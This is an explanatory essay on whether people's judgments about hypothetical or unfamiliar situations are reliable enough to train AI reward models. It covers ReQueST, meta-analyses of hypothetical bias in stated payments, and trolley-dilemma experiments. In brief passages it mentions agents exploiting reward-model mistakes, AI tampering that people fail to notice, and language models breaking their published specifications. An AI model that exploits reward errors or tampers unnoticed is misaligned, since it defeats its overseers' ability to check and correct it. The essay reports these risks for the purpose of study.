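# How reliable are human judgments about hypothetical and unfamiliar situations when they are used to teach AI systems preferences?

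## Why AI systems ask people about situations they have never met

Preference learning methods train AI systems on people's judgments of which outcomes or behaviours are better. Engineers use them when they cannot write the goal as a formula. For example, most people can recognise a well-cleaned table or a considerate driver, but nobody has an equation for either. A *preference query* is a question that lets a learning system infer what a person wants, such as "which of these two outcomes is better?" The *label* is the answer recorded in the training data. Designers fit a *reward model* to the labels so that it can score outcomes or behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has labelled. They then train the AI system to earn high scores from the reward model.

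In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of large language models typically show a person two replies to the same message, and the person can read both in full. But if a system will operate in new surroundings, or with abilities no earlier system had, its developers need to learn beforehand what people want in circumstances nobody has experienced. The people they ask have to rely mostly on imagination. How good their answers are is a question more about human judgment than about machines, and behavioural scientists have studied it for some sixty years.

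### How answers become a score

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, they picked the better clip, declared a tie, or said that they could not compare the two. Each answer took three to five seconds. About an hour of this work was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. The training data counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and excluded "cannot compare" answers, although a person with no preference might well give that answer.

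To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a logistic model of choice. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. An option that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these chances. Chess ratings are similar, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a game. To fit a reward model, the computer adjusts the scores to make the labels it has received as probable as possible.

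The formula assumes that a person has a fixed preference, which a single set of scores can express, and that answers depart from it only at random, less often as the gap between two options' scores widens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length guide to the method, describes observed preferences as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths and calls the model a useful approximation that often works well. Where these assumptions hold, mistakes do little harm beyond the expense of collecting more answers, because random errors cancel when a learner averages many of them. Systematic errors push answers in the same direction, so collecting more answers only increases the learner's confidence in a wrong score.

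Christiano and colleagues had to adjust the formula even for clips of a second or two. Human raters make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, on obvious pairs as well as close ones, so the team assumed that one answer in ten was a random choice between the two clips. This replaces the probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, which never rises above 95%, so a single mistake on an easy pair no longer changes the scores much. The adjustment accounts for carelessness, but it still treats every error as random.

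Other departures are harder to fix. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different attribute dominates each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, since A's score, r(A), would have to be greater than itself. Annotators also differ in their tastes, and answers about pairs do not contain enough information to recover the mixture.

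Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether raters' labels reflect preferences at all. They took people who had rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100 and split them by how often they contradicted themselves on similar prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. If the inconsistency were pure noise, the two averages should have been roughly equal. Some of the gap may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for self-contradiction, and the gap does not prove that the more consistent raters were right. But pooling everyone's answers does produce a lower average harm rating than the more consistent raters gave.

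### Where familiar cases run out

Even perfect labels can leave the learner stuck if they all concern ordinary situations. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate this with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway vehicle will hit several people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Suppose a learner wants to know whether its user is a consequentialist, who minimises the number of people harmed, or a deontologist, who in this case refuses to redirect harm onto someone who was safe. With some numbers filled in, the two accounts give these instructions:

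| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | divert | divert |
| 0 | 2 | stay | stay |
| 1 | 4 | stay | stay |
| 4 | 1 | divert | stay |

If the training environment contains only situations like the top three rows, even a million labels will not be enough to distinguish the two users. The reward model will still score the bottom row, but the score will depend on incidental details of how the model was fitted. Engineers call this problem *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it meets in use. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from people, warns that a learned reward may give arbitrary or misleading values to states its training data did not cover.

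The learner therefore has to ask about the bottom row. Few people have ever stood at such a switch, so the question the learner most needs answered is one the person has no experience with.

### ReQueST

Reddy and colleagues built a method called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") that finds such questions automatically. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of driving.

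The method starts with an agent acting at random. The computer uses recordings of this to fit a model of the environment that gives the probability of each starting state and of each next state after an action. It can then use the model to generate trajectories that nobody has recorded.

It then looks for invented trajectories that are worth a person's time. In principle the right measure is the value of information, meaning how much better the finished agent would perform once it had the answer. Computing that is intractable, and it would require knowing where the agent will end up working. Reddy and colleagues used four substitutes, and ReQueST generates a separate trajectory for each:

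- Uncertainty. The computer trains several reward models from different random starting points and searches for behaviour on which they disagree most.
- High predicted reward. Some behaviour that scores very well will turn out to be bad, and showing it to the user exposes the mistake before an agent can exploit it.
- Low predicted reward. Dangerous states are rare in ordinary data, and this search brings up more of them.
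- Novelty. The search favours trajectories far from everything the user has already labelled.

The user labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe, though Reddy and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons would also work. ReQueST refits its reward models to the enlarged set of labels and repeats the cycle until the user is satisfied with the reward model's predictions. The agent then plans its actions using both the environment model and the reward model.

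Left to itself, the search tends to produce nonsense, because the most informative image or movement may be one that could never occur. ReQueST therefore picks the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is one of the four criteria and p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory according to the environment model. The constant λ (lambda) sets the price of being unrealistic. At zero the search can go anywhere. A high value keeps it close to what the environment would really produce, at the risk of missing the interesting cases. The best setting varied. A simple navigation task needed λ = 0. In a car-racing video game the strictest setting worked best, and the search kept producing incomprehensible queries even at high values of λ until the team made it start from real recorded frames. Here the two aims pull apart: the further a query goes from ordinary experience, the more it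 can teach the learner and the harder it is for anyone to judge.

The clearest result comes from the navigation task, in which the agent had to cross a square map to a goal while avoiding a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training, but in the corner next to it during the test. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that could query the user only about places an agent actually reached in training. The agent followed the current reward model in one baseline and moved at random in the other. Neither baseline learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered one. Early in training, the reward model had wrongly extrapolated from a few examples that everything further up and to the right was good. The first high-reward queries were therefore about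 the far corner, and the user's answer of "neutral" corrected the error.

Reddy and colleagues deliberately made this test favourable to ReQueST, and they describe its layout as a sanity check. When the agent started in the same place in the test as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. Asking about hypothetical situations helped because of the distribution shift between training and test.

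A program with access to the true reward answered these queries in place of a human. In the navigation task, it checked whether a position lay inside the goal, inside the trap or outside both, so it was just as reliable about a corner that no agent had visited as about the starting point. The experiment shows which questions are worth asking if the answers are correct, but not whether people can answer them correctly. Reddy and colleagues doubted that people could do so for some tasks, such as running a public transit system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments, where a person may be unable to evaluate what the agent does.

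### Human labellers, and what followed

Three years later, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The task was to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching certain blocks. Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours to supply data for the environment model. Then, in two rounds totalling ten hours, one contractor per round watched invented clips and drew a curve over each to show how good every moment was.

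In the cliff-edge version, training the ReQueST agent caused between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events than training a standard reinforcement learning agent, and the remaining ones were contractors' own mistakes while exploring. The standard agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. It eventually collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent collected two on average.

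Rahtz and colleagues found that people could supply enough data and that a learned simulator could produce video clear enough to judge. They did not study what the contractors wanted. The instructions told them to draw the curve according to the distance to the nearest visible apple and to go negative near an edge or a block, so the contractors could make careless errors but could hardly be wrong about their own preferences. The researchers state their assumption that a human can recognise an unsafe state, and they expect that assumption to weaken as AI systems find ways of tampering that people do not notice.

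Work since the two versions of ReQueST has mostly changed how queries are generated. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, applied the idea to pairwise comparisons. *CRED* (2026) generates new environments as well as new trajectories, because a query's value depends on both its setting and the behaviour it shows.

The closest recent successor is *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026). When the team ran ReQueST on the car-racing game, generating one 50-step clip took more than three minutes, and the user had to wait about four hours in total for the safest model it produced. In the team's own method, the user spends five minutes driving inside the learned simulator, sometimes going off the road on purpose, then compares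 clips from those drives and says whether either was unsafe. Real people gave the feedback, again under a detailed protocol. When the team deliberately corrupted some of the answers, the method still worked fairly well with 60% of the answers about harmless pairs of clips wrong, but it failed once about 15% of the answers about pairs containing a danger were wrong.

Researchers also use hypothetical requests to test the written rules that language models are meant to follow. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as doing exactly what the user asked and protecting the user's business. They then picked out the requests on which twelve leading models disagreed, much as ReQueST searches for disagreement among its reward models.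 The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Automated judges found that all five OpenAI models had broken OpenAI's published rules on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where those five models disagreed strongly. Language models wrote the requests, answered them and judged the answers. The procedure is good at finding hard questions, but someone still has to decide the right answers.

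### Three ways an answer can fail

Suppose a learning system asks a healthy 40-year-old woman whether she would rather have help from a machine or a stranger if she could no longer dress herself. She answers "a machine". Her answer could mislead the system in at least three ways.

Someone who says what she would choose in a hypothetical situation might choose differently when she faces it. Researchers call it hypothetical bias when what people say they would choose or pay differs systematically from what they do when the choice is real. Detecting it requires comparing stated choices with real ones, ideally made by comparable people with the same options.

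Or she might choose the machine, as she said she would, and find life with it lonelier than she expected. That would be a failure of affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) makes the standard distinction between decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a choice, and experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels. A record of choices measures only decision utility. To learn about experienced utility, researchers have to follow people until the event happens and ask how they feel, preferably at the time, because Kahneman and colleagues report that people also make systematic errors when they rate past episodes.

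The annotator may also have had no view on the matter until she was asked, and formed one from whatever the words "machine" and "stranger" brought to mind. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this point to AI training. In their view, a judgment formed on the spot about a novel scenario is still informative because it shows which considerations mattered to the annotator, but it does not carry over cleanly to other contexts. Researchers can test for this problem without a real event by rewording the question, or asking it again some weeks later, and checking whether the answer changes while the situation stays the same.

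None of these tests can replace the others. The woman might give the same answer to every wording for ten years and still be wrong about what she will choose. A real choice that matched her prediction would confirm it, but would show nothing about her loneliness. The logistic model cannot represent these differences because it treats every departure from r as the same kind of noise.

Designers also have to decide which of these mismatches count as errors. If a system should do what its user would choose, her later disappointment does not make the label wrong. But a system that should leave her better off may learn the wrong thing even from a perfect prediction of her choice. And if she had no preference before the system asked, r had no true value for her answer to deviate from.

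## Stated payments compared with real payments

Economists have been measuring hypothetical bias since the 1970s, usually in money. Governments have to value many things that nobody sells, such as a clean coastline, so economists ask people for their *willingness to pay*, the most they would pay for it. Lawyers ran into the problem after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when they had to put a figure on soaking up the oil and protecting Alaska's wildlife (Crane 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*). If people say $50 but would really pay $20, anyone who relies on the survey badly overestimates the value, and so does an AI system that learns from the same kind of answer.

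### The standard experiment

Researchers split a group of people in half at random. One half says what they would pay for a product, knowing that no sale will follow. The other half can buy the product with real money. Researchers measure the bias by dividing the average amount stated by the average amount paid. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 2 means that people state twice what they pay. Some researchers instead test the same people both ways.

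The second group needs a reason to reveal its true maximum, since shoppers would rather name a low price. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, describe the usual solutions. In a Vickrey auction, everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a picture is worth $12 to a woman. If she bids $20 and the next bid is $15, she must pay $15 for something she values at $12. If she bids $8 and the best rival bid is $10, she misses a picture she could have had for $10. Bidding exactly $12 avoids both mistakes. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery works without rival bidders. She names her price, the experimenter draws a price at random, and she buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than her own.

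People in the hypothetical group pay nothing whatever they bid, so they have no financial reason to bid accurately. In a well-known experiment that Neill and colleagues published in 1994, people bid $109 on average when the payment was hypothetical and $12 when they had to pay, with extreme answers excluded. The hypothetical average was about nine times the real one. A shopping assistant that treated such hypothetical bids as what its owner would really pay would be willing to spend $60 on something the owner thought too expensive at $15.

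Other experiments found no gap. In 1987 Dickie and colleagues asked people what they would pay for pints of strawberries, and the answers agreed with what people paid when they could really buy them. Because results vary so much, researchers have tried to estimate the typical gap by pooling many experiments in a meta-analysis.

### Four attempts at a typical figure

In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) found 59 studies that reported both stated and real values. They kept the 28 that measured willingness to pay in currency and used the same procedure for stated and real values, so that differences in procedure would not be mistaken for hypothetical bias. These studies supplied 83 comparisons. In *Understanding hypothetical bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) reviewed more than 500 articles and included 131 studies. In *Factors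 Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020) pooled 87 studies, about half on private goods and half on public goods, such as national defence, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Schmidt and Bijmolt covered only consumer goods and services.

| Meta-analysis | Goods | Studies | Stated value divided by real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | public and private | 28 (83 comparisons) | mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
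| Penn and Hu | public and private | 131 | mean of almost 2 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | private only | 77 (115 comparisons) | 1.21, averaged on a logarithmic scale |
| Atozou and colleagues | public and private | 87 (462 comparisons) | mean 2.11, median 1.41 |

The figures are closer than they look, because some are means and others are medians. In a 2019 working paper for CIRANO, a research centre in Montreal, Atozou and colleagues summarised their data as showing that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two, which is the mean. Their median ratio of stated to real payments is 1.41, very close to the 1.35 of Murphy and colleagues, whose ratios ran from 0.76 to 25. A few very high ratios pull the mean above the median. For example, if five experiments give ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 9.0, the median is 1.3, but the single ratio of 9.0 raises the mean to 2.8. In about half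 of the comparisons people overstated by 40% or less, and in a minority they overstated by far more.

The minority of large overstatements are the main worry for someone designing an AI system. A learner could correct for a steady overstatement of 40% by dividing every answer by 1.4. But if some answers are accurate and others are nine times too high, it would first have to tell them apart.

Schmidt and Bijmolt's figure is lower partly because they removed two extreme comparisons, including the $109 experiment, and partly because averaging logarithms gives large ratios less weight. Their 21% may also be too low. They define their measure as the natural logarithm of the ratio, but the values they print for the two excluded comparisons, 0.9582 and 0.9079, are the base-10 logarithms of ratios of about nine and eight. If they calculated the other 115 values the same way, their average of 0.1889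 means an overstatement of about 54%. Their other percentages would also be too small, but the direction of each effect would not change.

The pooled figures are also lower because some experiments tried to reduce the bias, for instance by warning people about it or by discounting the answers of people who said they were unsure. These experiments supplied more than a third of the ratios that Atozou and colleagues collected. The median ratio was 1.08 with such methods and 1.58 without them. Most people answer preference queries without such corrections, so 1.58 is the better guide.

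Researchers agree less on what makes the bias larger. Of five earlier meta-analyses that Atozou and colleagues compared on this point, three found a smaller bias for private goods than for public ones, one found no clear difference, and one found a larger bias. In Atozou and colleagues' own data, the medians were almost identical, at 1.41 and 1.39. Results on students also conflict.

People seem to overstate what they would pay by a larger ratio when the amount is larger. In the simplest equation Murphy and colleagues fitted, a stated value of $7.18 predicts a real payment of $3.89, a ratio of 1.8, while a stated $26.55 predicts $10.24, a ratio of 2.6. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because an experiment in which people state unusually high values will also tend to have a high ratio. But Schmidt and Bijmolt, who classified products by their real value, also found somewhat more overstatement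 for expensive ones. They found clearly more for specialty goods, which buyers research at length before choosing, than for everyday purchases. Strawberries fit this pattern, since most people know how they taste and what they cost.

### Asking for choices instead of prices

To teach an AI system preferences, developers usually ask people to choose between options rather than name a price. Market researchers use a close equivalent called choice-based conjoint analysis, in which a person chooses repeatedly among products that differ in several features, including price, and may choose none of them. The analyst fits a score to each feature, much as engineers fit a reward model, and calculates willingness to pay from the scores.

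Many researchers expected this indirect method to give better answers than asking "what is the most you would pay?", because it resembles shopping. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice formats, as did Penn and Hu, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect questions overstated real payments by about ten percentage points more than direct ones. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people make their first choice more or less arbitrarily and then stay consistent with it, so their answers look like stable preferences but don't reflect what the product is worth to them.

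The two studies compared different things. Murphy and colleagues counted yes-or-no questions, referendums and payment cards (lists of amounts to pick from) as choice formats, along with conjoint analysis, and required the same procedure for stated and real values. Schmidt and Bijmolt did not require this. Of their 115 comparisons, 30 used indirect questions for the stated value, but only nine used an indirect method for the real one. At least 21 of the 30 therefore compared a figure calculated from choices with a direct payment, usually an auction bid. The change of method could account for some of the extra ten points, so that gap is weak evidence against asking for choices.

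*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 articles that compared answers to choice questions with something more realistic. The results varied by field: health studies often found negligible bias, transport and consumer studies usually found considerable bias, and environmental studies were mixed. Hypothetical answers do not always overstate value. Most travel studies find that people put a lower value on saving time in a survey than their real journeys imply. A single correction factor for all hypothetical answers would therefore make some of them less accurate.

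Haghani and colleagues also noticed that many studies found bias in how often people chose to buy anything at all, and in the total they would pay, but not in how they traded one feature against another. For example, a survey of beach visitors gave a reliable estimate of how strongly they respond to costs, but a biased estimate of how many trips they would make.

Random error explains part of this. Take the logistic formula used for reward models and add a constant k for how closely answers follow preferences:

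P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose people value option A two points more than option B, and k measures how closely their choices follow those values. If k is 1, they choose A 88% of the time. If the question is hypothetical and they pay less attention, so that k falls to 0.5, they choose A 73% of the time. Someone comparing these percentages would report a bias, even though the preference is the same in both cases. When an analyst calculates how many minutes of travel are worth one dollar, k cancels because it multiplies the weights of time and money alike. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) implies that when answers contain random error, it may be inappropriate to simply compare the proportions who chose each option under two procedures for measuring preferences.

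This makes hypothetical answers fairly useful for a system that balances speed against comfort on a journey its user has already decided to make. They are less useful for a system that judges whether people want a new service at all, because that depends on the figure people's hypothetical answers are most often wrong about.

### When people have a reason to tell the truth

In 2007, Carson and Groves set out the main economic theory of these errors, which concerns incentives. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) describes how this theory became the basis for current practice. A question is *incentive compatible* if telling the truth is the respondent's best strategy. A yes-or-no vote on a public project is incentive compatible if the survey is *consequential*, meaning that respondents believe their answers may affect what happens, and if payment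 is compulsory when the project goes ahead.

Suppose a town asks its residents to vote on restoring a wetland, which would cost each of them $20 in tax. A resident who values the wetland at $30 gains $10 if the measure passes and should vote yes, while one who values it at $10 loses $10 and should vote no. Neither can do better by misreporting. If the town instead asks residents whether they would donate, the one who values the wetland at $10 can say yes to help get the project started, then leave others to pay. If the survey affects nothing, no answer is better for the respondent than any other, so the theory cannot predict what people will say.

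Questions about new products can produce misleading answers in a similar way. A shopper who is mildly curious has reason to say "yes, I would buy it", because the answer doesn't commit her to buying and may bring the product to the shops. If asked for the most she would pay, she has reason to name a low figure in case the company uses it to set the price. The theory can therefore predict errors in either direction, depending on how respondents think their answers will be used.

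The evidence is encouraging but limited. Haghani and colleagues report that Vossler and colleagues tested the theory in field experiments in 2012 and concluded that hypothetical choices about public goods can be truthful if participants think they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. According to Crane, stressing that answers mattered removed 95% of the gap between stated and real spending in Penn and Hu's data. But few experiments have tried this, and only 17 of the comparisons that Atozou and colleagues gathered included an explicit question about consequences. Telling people that an answer is important may also just make them think harder, which would shrink the gap even if the incentive theory were wrong.

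Some results fit the theory less well. When Svenningsen and Jacobsen asked people about climate policy in 2018, it made almost no difference whether the imagined payment was a tax or a donation. The strawberry shoppers answered accurately even though their answers affected nothing. Incentives also do not explain why specialty goods produce more bias than groceries. Familiarity probably matters as well, since people need a reason to work out what they would do, but not to report it if they already know.

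An incentive to be truthful does not make an answer precise, either. Whitehead and colleagues collected 120 data sets from surveys that asked each person to say yes or no to a single price, the format the theory recommends. When they compared groups offered different prices, support rose with the price in 22% of cases, which should not happen if everyone answers carefully and the groups are large enough. On average, 23% of people still said yes at the top of the price range, and the most they would have paid is unknown. One standard formula for average willingness to pay gave a negative number in 18% of the data sets. Small samples explain some of these problems, so collecting more answers would help. About a fifth of the articles also used voluntary payments, which do not meet Carson and Groves's second condition.

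### Labellers who bear none of the consequences

Someone who rates replies for an AI company will not follow the medical advice in them or live with the household robot they describe. She has little to gain by misreporting, so the theory gives no reason to expect bias in one direction, but it also gives little reason to expect care. Her labels affect a model, though each is one of thousands and the effects fall on strangers. She may gain or lose depending on how fast she works, or on whether her labels follow the instructions and match other raters' labels.

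A labeller loses nothing by writing down the first thing that comes to mind. For many tasks this hardly matters. If one summary contains a wrong date and the other doesn't, she only has to check the dates. A question about how people would want to live with a technology that does not exist takes much more effort to answer well. A user who trains her own assistant has more reason to make that effort, because she will have to live with the result. But she may also learn to exaggerate if the assistant seems to underreact, as people do with human advisers.

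Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, brought willingness to pay into AI training. They argue that the standard method cannot distinguish small improvements from large ones. If nearly everyone prefers a reply without a spelling mistake in one comparison and a reply without a dangerous medical error in another, the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same weight. They asked labellers how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse reply with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 answers, with amounts such as 6.34 for replacing an error message with a real answer about data structures and 0.13 for a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family". Giving an amount took labellers about 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better reply.

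Participants in Whitfill and Slocum's study stated what they would pay but did not pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum note that real payments would be ideal, and they cite Schmidt and Bijmolt's meta-analysis among the evidence that willingness-to-pay questions are a robust way to measure how strongly people feel. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted further stated amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, which is good evidence that the amounts contain information that choices leave out. The test could not detect hypothetical bias, because the amounts used for training and testing were both hypothetical.

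A uniform bias would do no harm, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the spread of those amounts. If everyone doubled every figure, the first improvement would still count for about 49 times as much as the second. But if overstatement grows with the amount, as Murphy and colleagues found with ordinary goods, large improvements would count for too much compared with small ones, and rescaling would not correct it. Nobody has checked whether labellers overstate in this way, though an experimenter could do so by giving some of them a real budget and letting them keep what they do not spend.

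### Choices that nobody can make yet

All these experiments need a second group that faces the real choice. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues rank such benchmarks by realism, using the example of choosing a driving route. The least realistic is a driving simulator in which people pay real tolls. Next come trips that people make in their own cars on the researchers' instructions, then routes that drivers report themselves or record on a device they know about. The most realistic is data from mobile phone companies about journeys that no researcher has influenced. Among studies of choice questions, 39 used the least realistic kind of benchmark and only seven used the most realistic. Hu told Crane that researchers take "real" spending in experiments "with a grain of salt", because the shop may be a classroom fitted out to look like one. A twofold gap between stated spending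 and this kind of "real" spending could therefore be an underestimate.

Stated payments for a product that does not exist cannot be checked against real ones. Schmidt, Steiner and colleagues make this point about innovations in *Hitting the bullseye*, noting that until a company has built the product, it can only ask people what they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt compared innovations with established products and found no difference in bias once they allowed for other features of the experiments. But every innovation in their data was ready to sell, since otherwise nobody could have paid for it. Their result therefore covers new products that people could already buy, and gives little indication of the bias for a machine that would change how a household runs.

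The 40-year-old woman said she would rather have a machine than a stranger help her dress. Nobody has built that machine, so a second group can't make the same choice for real, and researchers can't calculate a ratio. Her answer could be as accurate as the strawberry shoppers' or as inaccurate as the $109 bids.

Even if the machine went on sale tomorrow, her payment would show only what she chooses. Murphy and colleagues assume that real payments measure willingness to pay without bias, which is reasonable for their purpose. But willingness to pay also depends on what a person can afford, so a poorer woman who needs the machine more might bid less for it.

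## Moral dilemmas judged on paper and faced in the laboratory

Many of the questions that AI developers need answered can't be put in terms of money. Should a self-driving car swerve towards one pedestrian to miss three? May a care robot hold back someone who insists on walking out into the snow? The creators of MIT's Moral Machine put trolley dilemmas about self-driving cars to the public. They wanted the answers to start a public discussion about how to program such cars, as Furey and Hill (2020) explain in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*.

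Researchers cannot stage a crash to check these answers. For decades, psychologists mostly relied on what people said about imaginary cases. A few teams have since created laboratory dilemmas in which the harm is mild enough to inflict or easy enough to fake.

### One mouse or five

The best-known attempt is *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), a study from Ghent University in Belgium. Students first read ten dilemmas in the style of the trolley problem. They rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several, and separately how appropriate it would be to refuse.

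One to two weeks later, each student came alone to a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The timer started at once. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. The team used mice because human victims would have had to consent, which would have changed the dilemma.

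Accounts of the experiment give its size as either 208 or 192, and both numbers refer to the students who were due to face the real choice. Of the 208 who filled in the questionnaire, 15 never came to the laboratory and one left after seeing the equipment, so 192 remained. Another 83 students from the same pool rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

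In the laboratory, 84% pressed the button to keep the shock from reaching five mice, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. This surprised the researchers, because the leading theory of moral judgment holds that emotion makes people refuse to do harm, and a live mouse should arouse more emotion than a written description of one.

Answers to the ten written dilemmas predicted who would press the imaginary button. Each extra point in favour of sacrifice multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 2.14, enough to raise a 66% chance to 81%. For the real button the multiplier was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1, meaning no relationship. However, among students who pressed the button, those who had favoured sacrifice on paper pressed it sooner. Students who had favoured sacrifice also reported less doubt and discomfort, whichever choice they made.

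On average, students said they had been 55% sure that the mice would get no shocks, though only 12 were completely certain. Most felt very uncomfortable, and the results stayed the same when the team left out the sceptics. Still, many of the students facing the "real" choice thought the harm might not happen.

### What the critics found

Four commentaries followed in the same journal, and Bostyn and Roets (2019) answered them in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* Evans and Brandt raised the main statistical objection, that finding one link significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accept this and add that 275 students were too few for such a test. But they maintain that the real-choice group alone was large enough to have a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one on paper.

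That figure looks too high. A multiplier of 1.35 with the reported z-value of 0.83 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. With so much uncertainty, the experiment had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a multiplier of 2.14.

Two features of the design may also have weakened the link. The students who imagined the mice answered straight after the written dilemmas, while the others waited at least a week. And each student chose only once whether to press. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this field, reports mixed evidence that dilemma answers predict behaviour, and notes that many studies rely on single observations, which contain a lot of measurement error.

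Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, scored the written answers differently. They subtracted each student's rating of refusal from the rating of sacrifice, since the real choice was between those two options. The multiplier rose to 1.56, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.077). The original analysis had found the data 5.6 times as probable without a link as with one. With the new score, this ratio fell to 0.95, so the data favoured neither possibility.

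Bostyn and Roets object that subtraction loses information, because a student who approves of both options gets the same score as one who rejects both. They are right, but the finding of "no link" is weak evidence if it depends on which of two reasonable scores is used. The gap between 84% and 66% does not depend on the scoring.

Plunkett and Greene also think the experiment set too high a standard for trolley problems. Most people approve of hitting a switch to divert the trolley onto one person, but most disapprove of pushing one person off a footbridge to stop it, and psychologists learn about moral thinking from this contrast. They compare complaining that the dilemmas fail to predict individual behaviour to complaining that an optical illusion fails to measure eyesight. This defends the use of dilemmas in psychology but does little to reassure AI developers, who would be using the answers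 to measure what people want.

People can also be less willing to harm one person to spare several when the choice is real than when it is hypothetical. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford describe their earlier experiment, in which five children in a Ugandan orphanage would each lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch that took a meal from one other child. Among British participants, 91% of those who imagined the choice said they would click, and 80% of those who really faced it did. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73% and 49%.

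Bostyn and Roets reply that the children would have had no extra meals without the experiment, and that the loss happened weeks later on another continent. Taking away a gift may well feel different from causing pain to an animal in the same room. But if the direction of the error depends on such details, a single correction will work no better for answers to moral dilemmas than for the amounts people say they would pay.

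### Shocks to people

Members of the Ghent group later found a way to use human targets. The first version of their paper, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), reported on 438 participants. The published version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), added a second study and brought the total to 794.

Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants first answered written dilemmas, including one about a general who could bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later they met three people who were working with the researchers and had electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to have the third person shocked instead. In one version, participants made that choice by walking up to the third person, looking them in the eye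 and pressing a button on their shoulder. This time the shocks were real, and the participants watched them.

In these experiments, written answers predicted real choices, but not strongly. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" and says people's answers gave a rough sketch of what they would do. These experiments were much larger than the one with mice and used real shocks, so they are better evidence that a person's written answers give some information about how that person will act.

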